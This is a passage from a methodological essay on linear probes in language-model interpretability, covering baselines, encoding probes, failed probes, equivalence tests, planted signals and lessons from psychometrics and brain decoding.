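| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160m | Everything after the token embeddings | Final layers, clearly |

In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did clearly better than the random networks. This is good evidence that beating 50% on this task means little. It is poor evidence that BERT doesn't represent sentiment, because the probes learned from about 900 sentences at a time, with activations of 768 numbers averaged over each sentence, and could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The later layers did show a rising trend.

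For parts of speech, probes on the trained model beat probes on a model with random weights only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information. Much of it is available from the tokens themselves and is still there after they pass through random layers.

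In the places experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained token embeddings, so the comparison measures what the later layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R squared of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. At the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. That number is large because the random networks barely differed from each other, not because the gain in R squared was large.

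Random rotations of the activations, which the paper also lists as a possible baseline, do not work for the usual linear probes. With a ridge penalty, a probe refitted after a rotation makes the same predictions as before, so the real score and the baseline would be identical.

### Static word vectors on four published results

Barenholtz reran the published analyses of place, time, pain and emotion with static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. Each word's vector has 300 numbers, and the vector for a name or sentence is the average of its words' vectors, regardless of word order. For places and historical figures, Barenholtz used the original names, the original training and test sets, and the same kind of ridge probe.

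Probes on the static vectors reached an R squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. Probes on Llama-2-7B's activations reached 0.87 and 0.78. Those activations contain 4,096 numbers instead of 300, but reducing them to 300 principal components lowered the scores by at most 0.02, so the extra dimensions explain little of the gap. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over each name gave scores of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static vectors, so the gap does not come mainly from combining the tokens in a name.

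An average of word vectors cannot distinguish between people or places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, learned from the links between articles and the words around those links. The table covers the names that have such a vector. The correlation measures how well a probe orders places by latitude within a country, or people by year of death within a century.

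| Representation | Latitude, R squared | Longitude, R squared | Median error | Correlation within countries | Year of death, R squared | Median error | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
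| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on year of death. They already distinguish between different places named Paris, and they also have the advantage of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

A predictor can reach a high R squared with little geographic information. One that is given only a place's country, and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training examples, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A predictor given only the century in which a person died scores 1.00 after rounding. Most of the language models' advantage therefore comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also do.

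However, one of Barenholtz's own analyses weakens the case against a map. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe. The new probe ordered places within countries better, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe apparently fit differences between countries, where most of the error was, at the expense of differences within them. Removing the static vectors' contribution as well lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the ordering within countries is not linearly predictable from those vectors. A fair comparison would also remove country membership from the static vectors and refit their probe.

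Barenholtz also left out whole continents and whole periods. Every representation located places in the missing continent worse than a constant guess at the overall mean. R squared for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, and −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. This is a severe test because, with the Americas missing, for example, a probe has to predict longitudes that hardly occur in its training data. Llama-2's median longitude error in that case was 152 degrees. The representations differed more clearly on time. With each of five periods left out in turn, R squared was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors.

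For pain, Barenholtz used the original sentences and the same difference-of-means method. On the main dataset, static vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. On the stricter template, static vectors scored 0.77 to 0.80 and the language models 0.85 to 0.94. The language models' scores come from the best of many layers, which favours them slightly. An independent review had concluded that vocabulary could not explain the pain results, because simpler classifiers based on the surface of the text, such as keyword counts, scored at most 0.73 on the main dataset and 0.67 on the stricter template. Static vectors score about halfway between those classifiers and the language models, so a weak text baseline can make researchers too confident that vocabulary doesn't explain a probe's accuracy.

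The pain direction's similarity to negative emotion depends on the comparison sentences, and static vectors reproduced this pattern too. With GloVe, the cosine rose from 0.23 to 0.76 when neutral sentences replaced the controls, almost the same change as in the language models. But static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences poorly (AUROC 0.66 to 0.71), whereas every language model separated the two.

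The emotion comparison is less direct because the original stories are not public. Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions, which forbid naming the emotion. On new topics, static vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 and picked the right one of 12 in 41% to 51% of cases. The vector for the emotion's name, with no training stories, still gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Evidently, stories that avoid an emotion's name still contain words that often appear with it. No language model was tested on these stories, so the comparison cannot show how much better one would do. Averaged word vectors also cannot be used to test the Tylenol prompts, in which only the dose changes, or to explain the effects of steering.

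### Ties and wins

A tie with a baseline is not evidence that the model lacks the information. Probes on the Wikipedia vectors and on Pythia have nearly the same R squared on coordinates, but the median error is half as large for Pythia, so nearly equal scores can come from quite different predictions. The model and the baseline could also contain the same information. When Barenholtz added the word vectors to the language models' activations, R squared rose by at most 0.01, which suggests that the activations already held nearly everything a linear probe could get from the word vectors.

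To find out what the model adds, a researcher can train one probe on the baseline features and another on those features plus the activations, then compare them on the same held-out examples. If the second probe does better, the activations provide something that the first probe could not extract from the baseline features. The baseline needs as much tuning as the probe, because a badly regularised text classifier makes any language model look good by comparison. The most informative examples are those where the baseline features suggest the wrong answer, such as a town whose name sounds as if it belongs to another country.

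Beating the baseline does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a large set. The features with the largest probe weights overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's behaviour. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often than switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Switching off the probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour.

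Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The accuracy of a syntax probe on a model does not explain how well that model does on tests of specific grammatical constructions.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the pictures in questions to nine vision-language models with black images. Linear probes distinguished the black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, yet the models made up answers about the black images at rates between 1.1% and 99.4%. Hong and Quan ran controls with random labels, but they claim only that the activations register the missing picture, not that this signal affects the answer. A more demanding baseline would have changed little, since a classifier that measures brightness could also tell the images apart. The result is useful because it shows that a failure to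 register the missing picture does not explain the invented answers.

### Predicting activations from features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of the probe to deal with correlated features. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the *activations* from a list of features, such as the words, the grammar and the speaker's identity. They then leave out one set of features, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the activations' variance on held-out examples remains unexplained:

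$$\text{contribution of }A=R^2_{\text{all features}}-R^2_{\text{all except }A}$$

For BERT, leaving grammar out of the regression made a difference even though the static word vectors stayed in, so grammar did not seem decodable only because it correlates with the words. The words still contributed more than the grammar.

The encoding probe also puts different features on one scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, these accuracies cannot be used to judge which feature contributes more to the activations. By the encoding probe's measure, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker did. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the upper layers reflected almost only the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still decode the speech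 sounds there.

A feature with a small contribution can still be important to the model, because the measure counts variance and a direction with little variance can affect the output. The results also depend on the list of features, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Static vectors miss some aspects of words, and some of the contribution credited to grammar could come from those aspects.

An encoding probe could test whether activations for the city statements reflect truth beyond the plausibility of the text. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is a weighted sum of truth, log probability and noise, with truth and log probability scaled to a variance of 1. If truth has weight $\beta$ and its correlation with log probability is $\rho$, leaving it out raises the unexplained variance by

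$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.85, as Marks and Tegmark reported, leaving one out reduces the fit by only 28% as much as it would if they were uncorrelated, so detecting the reduction takes more data. When two features are perfectly correlated, as the kind of reasoning and the source dataset are in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, leaving out either one doesn't change the fit. No regression in either direction can then separate them without new examples in which they differ.

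## Reading a failed probe as a missing concept

A probe score near chance is less informative than a high one, because it shows only that this probe, with these labels, at this layer and token, did not decode the label. Papers often consider too few of the possible reasons for a low score. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains probes to recover intermediate results from a model's written reasoning, such as the number of open brackets. It states that low accuracy suggests the information is "either not captured or is not linearly accessible". But it uses a single fixed ridge penalty and locates the activations by pattern matching, so a poor penalty or a wrong position could also produce a low score.

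### Ways to miss information that is there

| Why the probe fails | How to check |
|---|---|
| Too few labels | Train on increasing numbers of labels and see whether the score is still rising |
| Badly chosen penalty | Try values across several orders of magnitude, and widen the range if the best one is at either end |
| PCA dropped the informative directions | Refit with all components |
| Wrong layer or token | Probe every layer and several token positions |
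| Non-linear coding | Train a small neural network on the same activations |
| Noisy labels | Have a second person label a sample and measure how often the two agree |
| Few texts express the concept | Score the texts that do express it separately |
| The fit did not converge | Check the accuracy on the training examples |

The researcher should make all these choices on validation data and repeat the whole search in any permutation test.

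The reasoning study used scikit-learn's default penalty. Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty added about six to eight percentage points on their three hardest datasets, enough to turn a weak result into a clear one. PCA can do more damage than an untuned penalty, as when it dropped the only direction that carried the label in the two-direction example.

The probe's location can matter even more. Wu and Wei probed for truth at the last token in every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. AUROC was 0.018 to 0.085 lower at the last layer than at the best one, and only 0.52 to 0.60 at the first. In the three models where they compared ways of using the tokens, the last token did best with 100 labels, while a learned weighting of the last 64 tokens did best with 10,000.

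Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a much sharper effect of position. They had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing through puzzles with several candidate answers, and probed its activations for the answer it would finally give. Probe accuracy was 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named that answer. It rose to 85.7% one token before and fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

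A linear probe can fail completely when a model encodes a concept non-linearly. Suppose the concept is whether two features agree, and the activations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when they do and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when they don't. Every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.5, but a small neural network can classify all four points correctly. This problem seems to be rare when the concept is truth. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units, the AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 over 13 models.

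In *PoolBench* (2026), both linear and neural network probes stay near chance on some concepts in three models. The paper says this rules out detection by a more expressive probe. That claim is too strong, because the neural network's failure rules out only encodings it could have learned from the available examples.

A probe can also score poorly because most of the texts have nothing to do with the concept. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the example of an auditor whose probe for gender separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly. On ordinary text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the AUROC is 0.70. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a marker that the probe reads perfectly, the best possible score is

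$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=1-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

because the probe can only guess when neither text in a pair has a marker. This gives 0.755 for $\alpha=0.3$ and 0.595 for $\alpha=0.1$, with no change in the model.

### A small model at 1,000 labels

Wu and Wei's scaling law gives a sense of how easily a shortage of labels can look like a missing concept. For their all-layer linear probe on truth judgement in Qwen2.5 models, the law puts the lowest error a 0.5B model can reach at $0.15\times0.5^{-0.22}$, or 0.175. At 1,000 labels, the share of the distance from chance to that floor that the probe still has to cover is

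$$\frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400+1{,}000\sqrt{0.5}}\approx 0.83$$

Its error is therefore 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83, or 0.44, which means an AUROC of 0.56.

| Labels | AUROC, 0.5B model | AUROC, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

A study that stopped at 1,000 labels could conclude that the small model lacks a concept of truth and that the large one has acquired it. With a million labels, a probe can clearly decode the truth from both models, and the difference between them is one of degree.

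The small model's score might not even reach significance. Hai and Li give the standard error of an AUROC when the probe is at chance, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative test examples:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}}$$

With 100 true and 100 false test statements, the standard error of the AUROC for a probe at chance is 0.041, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUROC of 0.567. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.556 would score below 0.567 about 60% of the time.

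These figures come from a fitted curve with a typical error of 0.030 in AUROC and a worst error of 0.115, so the prediction of 0.56 could be off by as much as its distance from chance. A separate fit to the 0.5B model alone suggests about 0.54. The curve somewhat underestimates the 72B model, whose measured AUROC passed 0.85 at about 790 labels. But the measurements support the main point without the curve. The small model needed about 310,000 labels to reach 0.80, compared with 480 for the 72B model, and it reached 0.82 with a million. This difference shows that the information is less accessible in the small model, but it isn't evidence that the small model lacks it.

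### Linear probes and the logit lens

A second method, such as the logit lens, can reveal what a probe missed, and the logit lens doesn't require training a probe. A language model's final step multiplies the last activation by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. If "moon" then ranks near the top, the activation already favours "moon" as output.

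Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared the two methods on 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. They trained each copy to play a guessing game with one of five secret words, which it must never say. Half the copies give hints and half refuse. Linear probes identified the secret word, or recognised the original model, with at least 98.3% accuracy (chance was 16.7%) at every layer and for every kind of prompt, including unrelated ones such as arithmetic.

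The logit lens did much worse. Raw activations mostly reflect what all responses have in common, so Bersia and Gaintseva applied the lens to the average difference between a fine-tuned copy's activations and the original model's. The secret word ranked high when a copy was giving hints, but in some settings with refusals or unrelated prompts, its rank was close to the baseline for shuffled labels.

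The comparison makes the probes look better than it should, because activations from the same 20 copies appeared in both the training and test folds. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may have detected the copy rather than the word. They also trained probes on one type of copy and tested them on others. They report that the signal transferred across many conditions, which is some evidence that copies with the same word share that signal.

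They found a similar gap in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One oracle had been trained on a copy of the model whose secret word was "leaf". When it read activations from a "leaf" copy that was giving hints, the logit lens at the oracle's layer 33 gave "leaf" a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in an oracle trained on the original model. Yet probes at that layer distinguished the five secret words with similar accuracy in the two oracles (93.0% and 94.3%). A researcher using only the lens would have concluded that the first oracle no longer represented the word.

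The lens checks one fixed direction per word, the one the model uses to output that word. Training a model not to say a word lowers the lens's score for that word. A probe can use any direction but needs labels to find one, so the lens could be more sensitive when there are very few labels.

### Removing a direction without effect

*Refit the Probe* shows that information is usually still in a model's activations after the probe's direction $\hat w$ is removed, which means replacing each activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$. Researchers also infer that a model does not need the information if it does its task as well as before when the rest of the model is run on these changed activations, but that doesn't follow if the information is still there.

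Suppose an activation holds the same value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. The model can do the same, but if it reads only the first coordinate, its performance collapses. In both cases $y$ is still in the activation, so the model's performance doesn't show whether it could do the task without $y$.

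The paper tested this on small networks that tracked a running state, such as whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones. After it removed one direction, a refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. It then repeated the removal, as in amnesic probing, until either no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed.

This reversed the result on two of the three tasks. Removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. On the third task, counting open brackets, removing 100 random directions reduced it by 31% to 64%, so the comparison has to use fewer directions. Removing 32 of the probe's directions reduced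 the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

A failed probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the concept. In one run of a Mamba network, removing 23 directions from the last layer's activations reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network's own accuracy didn't fall. The network computes its answer from these activations, so they evidently still contained the information in a form that the probe didn't detect.

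Such experiments assume that the intervention removes everything the model represents about the concept, which Lin and Liu (2026) call "intervention completeness" in *Position*. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section stating assumptions of this kind. Refitting a probe after the intervention is an easy partial check, because if the new probe succeeds, the removal was incomplete.

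### Testing for absence

An ordinary significance test cannot establish that a probe is at chance, since it may fail to find a difference only because the test set is small. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that a meaningful signal is present. The researcher sets in advance a threshold below which a signal would be too weak to matter, and claims absence only if the upper confidence bound on the signal lies below it.

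Suppose the threshold is an AUROC of 0.55 and the probe scores 0.52. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors:

| Test examples | Standard error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.587 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.541 | Below the threshold |
| 36,000 | 0.003 | 0.525 | Below the threshold, but clearly above chance |

With 200 examples, the score is compatible with both chance and a signal well above the threshold. With 2,000, the researcher can reject an AUROC of 0.55 or more ($p=0.01$). An AUROC far below 0.5 would also be a signal, with the ranking reversed, so the researcher needs a second test to reject values of 0.45 or less, and here the result passes it easily. If a probe is truly at chance, about 1,140 test examples give it an 80% probability of passing both tests.

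The last row of the table shows why to set a threshold. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. It therefore reports the narrowest margin around 0.5 that passes both tests, which also avoids having to choose a margin. In the example with a test set of 2,000, this margin is 4.1 points of AUROC.

Equivalence tests are often inconclusive. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which studies confounds in a test of whether models give in to users, uses 196 items to confirm that one effect is null to within 4.5 percentage points. It leaves another effect unresolved because the data can bound it only to within 15.2 points.

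The standard error must also be based on the number of independent units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a "bounded absence", meaning an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, based on 195 measurements from only 75 prompts. If measurements from the same prompt always agreed, the smallest effect the study could detect would rise from 0.335 to 0.54 standard deviations. According to the paper, the result no longer comfortably meets the 0.4 bound when each prompt counts as one unit.

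Rare concepts need larger test sets. With 100 balanced test texts, a marker must appear in about 16% of them for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the probe reads the marker perfectly. With 1,000 texts, 5% is enough. Hai and Li argue that below such limits, an auditor should call the audit "underpowered" and not call the model "unbiased".

### Positive controls and planted signals

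An equivalence test puts an upper bound on how well one fitted probe performs, but it doesn't limit what the model represents. The scaling law puts the 0.5B model's AUROC at 0.52 with 316 labels. With 36,000 test examples, that probe would pass the equivalence test in the table, yet a million labels raise the AUROC to 0.82. To claim that the model lacks a concept, a researcher also has to show that the procedure would have found the concept if it were there.

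One way to check whether a failed probe reflects a missing concept is to run the same procedure on a positive control, a property the model is known to represent. The control should be about as hard to find as the concept being tested. In the 0.5B model, Wu and Wei's probe for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.80 with about 600 labels, whereas the truth probe needed about 310,000. A researcher with 600 labels whose harm probe succeeded and whose truth probe failed would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model represents truth.

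Planting a signal gives more control over how hard the signal is to detect. The researcher picks a direction, shifts the activations of positive examples by a distance $a$ along it and those of negative examples by $a$ in the opposite direction, and reruns the whole analysis, including PCA and the choice of penalty. Repeating this with different values of $a$ shows how weak a signal the analysis can detect.

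In the earlier Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, an ideal probe would reach an AUROC of 0.76 on a shift of half a standard deviation. A difference-of-means probe reaches 0.53 when trained on 200 examples and 0.67 when trained on 10,000. If the signal were so weak that an ideal probe reached only 0.55, a difference-of-means probe would need about a million examples to reach 0.54. Detection is easier in real activations because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but the calculation suggests that a failed probe can realistically rule out only fairly strong signals.

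*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applied this method to its own null result. It injected a known signal at several strengths and repeated the whole procedure each time. Detection became reliable only when the injected signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data, and the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

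Han and colleagues used both kinds of control. Their puzzle-solving model often mentioned a wrong candidate before it named its final answer. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before such a mention, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. The candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, so the activations and the training procedure were sound. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for chance, although the same design could recover a planted final-answer signal at a tenth of its full strength.

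This null result is better supported than most, but it does not establish that the information is absent. With 353 positions, the upper bound on the second probe's accuracy is about 25.7%, seven points above chance. On a larger set of 883 positions, some of them after the model had already named its answer, the final answer was weakly but detectably decodable. Han and colleagues also note that their planted signal shows only that the probe can detect one direction, and the model may encode the answer differently. In a follow-up comparison, the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably, so they reported the comparison as incomplete rather than as evidence that the information was absent.

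A learning curve that has flattened adds to the case that the concept is absent, provided the curve covers enough labels. Curves can also be flat at the start. Under the law, the 0.5B model's AUROC rises only from 0.50 to 0.52 between 32 and 316 labels, which would look like a plateau at chance on a plot. A planted signal helps to distinguish a slow start from a true plateau. If the analysis recovers the planted signal with 5,000 labels and the real score stays at chance from there to 100,000, the researcher has good grounds to say that the model has no linear code as strong as the planted signal at that layer and token.

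## What carries over from psychometrics and brain decoding

Decades before anyone probed a neural network, psychologists used weighted sums of test scores to predict outcomes such as students' grades. They found that equations fitted to one group of people often predicted badly for another. A linear probe makes the same kind of prediction from activations. Brain researchers adopted the approach around 2001, with voxels as the predictors. Much of what the two fields learned applies to probes unchanged, but some of it depends on how slow, expensive and noisy it is to measure people.

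### Shrinkage and Wherry's formula

In 1931, Larson divided the data from an educational study at random, fitted a multiple regression to one part and tried it on the other. The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell, and psychologists named this drop shrinkage. According to Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Larson drew reckless conclusions from the size of the drop, which led Wherry to publish a correction the same year:

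$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $p$ the number of predictors. Suppose a regression with 40 predictors fits 100 people with an R squared of 0.50. The corrected value is $1-0.50\times99/59$, or 0.16. The correction is large because 40 predictors that were pure noise would reach an average R squared of 40/99, or 0.40, on 100 people.

The 0.16 estimates how well the best possible weights would predict in the whole population. The weights fitted to these 100 people will do worse than that on new people. Kennedy, in *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, describes confusion between the two quantities as a persistent problem. A formula by Stein estimates the score of the fitted weights on new people:

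$$1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}\cdot\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n}$$

In the example this gives −0.43, so the squared errors would be 43% larger than those from guessing the mean for everyone. Another formula from the same literature gives a correlation of about 0.2 between the predictions and the actual scores, but the predictions vary far too much from person to person. When Kennedy simulated samples of 30 to 150 people and kept the best five to seven of nine predictors, Stein's formula was the most accurate in 12 of 18 settings, and Wherry's was the most biased in almost all of them.

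Claudy tested several such formulas on 16 populations in *Multiple regression and validity estimation in one sample* (1978) and suggested that cross-validation might no longer be necessary for some purposes. That won't work for most probes, because both formulas break down when predictors outnumber cases. With 200 statements and 4,096 activation values, the denominator in Wherry's formula is −3,897. A ridge probe with a training R squared of 0.95 would get a "corrected" value of 1.003, above the maximum possible value of 1. Reducing the activations to 50 components makes the formula usable again, but it still doesn't correct for choosing the layer and the number of components by looking at the scores, a correction that a held-out test set doesn't need.

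### Cureton's tags and Mosier's designs

In "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney" (1950), Cureton made a psychological test from random tosses. He tossed 85 numbered tags once for each of 29 students and treated the side of each tag that landed up as the student's answer to one item. He then kept the 24 tags that best separated students with good grades from the rest, and scored the students on those. The scores correlated with grades at 0.82.

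Chance alone would produce a value of about that size. With 29 students, the correlation between an irrelevant tag and the grades has a standard deviation of 0.19. The 24 strongest of 85 such correlations average about 0.30 in absolute value, and adding up those tags, each with the sign of its correlation, gives a score that correlates with grades at about 0.84. Cureton dismissed any validity figure computed from the data used to pick the items as "Baloney!" Half a century later, cancer researchers made the same mistake when they selected genes using all their samples, as did brain researchers who used the same scans for both selection and analysis.

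Cureton, Mosier, Katzell and Wherry contributed to a symposium on cross-validation in 1951. Mosier's paper distinguished cross-validation, where the new people come from the same population as the original ones, from validity generalisation, where they come from a different population. A single "validation" figure may not show which of the two was tested. For probes, testing on a random split of city statements corresponds to cross-validation, and testing on someone else's dataset corresponds to validity generalisation. Mosier also proposed fitting an equation to each half of a sample and testing it on the other half, which is two-fold cross-validation.

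In his 1974 paper, Stone added the choice of settings to cross-validation. He used cross-validation to choose among predictors and then a further round to assess that choice, a "two-deep" analysis that corresponds to nested cross-validation. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes between predicting a known outcome and measuring an attribute that nobody can observe directly. These are different kinds of validity and call for different research. A truth probe that predicts labels taken from a gazetteer has the first kind. The claim that it measures the model's representation of truth needs evidence of the second kind, for example that its score follows truth on statements that are true but implausible or false but plausible.

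In 2017, Yarkoni and Westfall argued that psychologists had spent so much effort explaining data they had already seen that many of their theories could predict little about new data. They recommended cross-validation, regularisation and larger samples, and described trying analyses until one gives a significant result as a form of overfitting.

Selective reporting can inflate results even if each analysis is done correctly. Yarkoni (2009) considered brain studies with 20 people, a true correlation of 0.4 and a significance threshold of 0.005. An observed correlation has to exceed 0.6 to be significant in such a study, so only 13% of tests detect the effect, and the correlations in those tests average 0.69. The same inflation can occur in work on probes when researchers correlate a probe score with some behaviour across a dozen models and publish only the significant correlations.

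### Reliability and noisy labels

A person who takes the same questionnaire twice gets two different scores. Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that does not come from measurement error, and one way to estimate it is to correlate the two sets of scores. If two measures A and B both contain independent errors, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the underlying traits:

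$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

This is the attenuation formula. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) used it in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* to identify implausibly high correlations. They estimated that personality measures rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and brain scans rarely above 0.7. Even a perfect relationship would then give an expected correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.8\times0.7}$, or 0.74. Many studies reported higher correlations, including 0.88 from 13 people and 0.96 in another study. Researchers answered questions about their methods for 53 articles. For 28 of these, they had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation from the same data.

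A network run twice on the same text gives almost the same activations, so the reliability on that side is close to 1. The labels can still be unreliable. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a labeller gets a random share $e$ of each class wrong. A probe whose true accuracy is $a$ then has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a(1-2e)+e$$

and AUROC changes by the same formula. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect probe scores 90% and a probe that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The researcher can estimate $e$ from how often two people agree when they label the same texts independently:

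| Agreement between two labellers | Errors per labeller | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 82% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% |

A probe can agree with a labeller more often than a second labeller does. When the label is a quantity such as a rating, the highest possible R squared equals the label's reliability. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.6, a perfect probe would have an R squared of 0.6 and a correlation of about 0.77 with one rater's scores.

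Errors in the training labels do much less harm if they are random. In the earlier Gaussian example, they shrink the difference between the class means without changing its expected direction, so with 10% of the labels wrong, a probe needs about 56% more training examples to be as accurate as one trained on correct labels. A researcher who can check only some of the labels should usually check those in the test set.

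The cap doesn't apply if the labelling errors are systematic. A language model that writes the labels may tend to mark confident statements as true, and a probe can learn that bias along with the concept. Its score may then exceed the cap because it also predicts some of the labeller's errors.

Neuroscientists often divide a predictive score by an estimate of the highest score that noise in the data allows, according to *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022). This is useful for probes too, especially when comparing concepts whose labels differ in quality. The unadjusted score should still appear beside the adjusted one, since underestimating the labels' reliability can make a mediocre probe look excellent.

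### Brain decoding since 2001

In 2001, Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were looking at faces, houses and several kinds of object. They compared the pattern of activity for each category in one half of the scans with the patterns in the other half, and could identify the category from the match. Later studies replaced this comparison with trained classifiers, but still tested them on scans that were not used in training.

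In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) use magnetic recordings of brain activity from 20 people who saw 48 pictures, half of them of living things, 32 times each. A classifier trained to detect living things could succeed on new showings of familiar pictures by recognising the pictures. To prevent this, they leave all showings of some pictures out of training and test the classifier on those pictures. A matched or grouped split guards against the same problem in probes.

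Their design also includes two checks that are easy to copy. People pressed one button for living things and another for everything else, and the buttons swapped roles between blocks so that the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting the finger movement. The recordings also start 100 milliseconds before each picture appears. Accuracy in that interval should be at chance, so higher accuracy suggests an error in the analysis.

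In a language model, the tokens before the one that settles whether a statement is true are equivalent to the interval before the picture appears in a brain decoding experiment. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the activation at "Chicago" can't depend on "Canada", which comes later. If every city appears equally often in true and false statements, a probe for truth should score at chance on activations at the city's name. A score well above chance there suggests leakage or an unbalanced dataset.

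Grootswagers and colleagues distinguish decoding for science from decoding for brain-computer interfaces. People who build interfaces want the highest accuracy and compare it between systems. Neuroscientists want to know whether information is available, and they generally don't treat differences in accuracy between studies as meaningful. Probing papers sometimes mix the two aims when they rank models by accuracy on datasets that differ in size, difficulty and label quality. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein object that a classifier can decode information the brain does not use, and their objection applies to any study of either kind that makes claims about representation.

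### Body mass and brain scans

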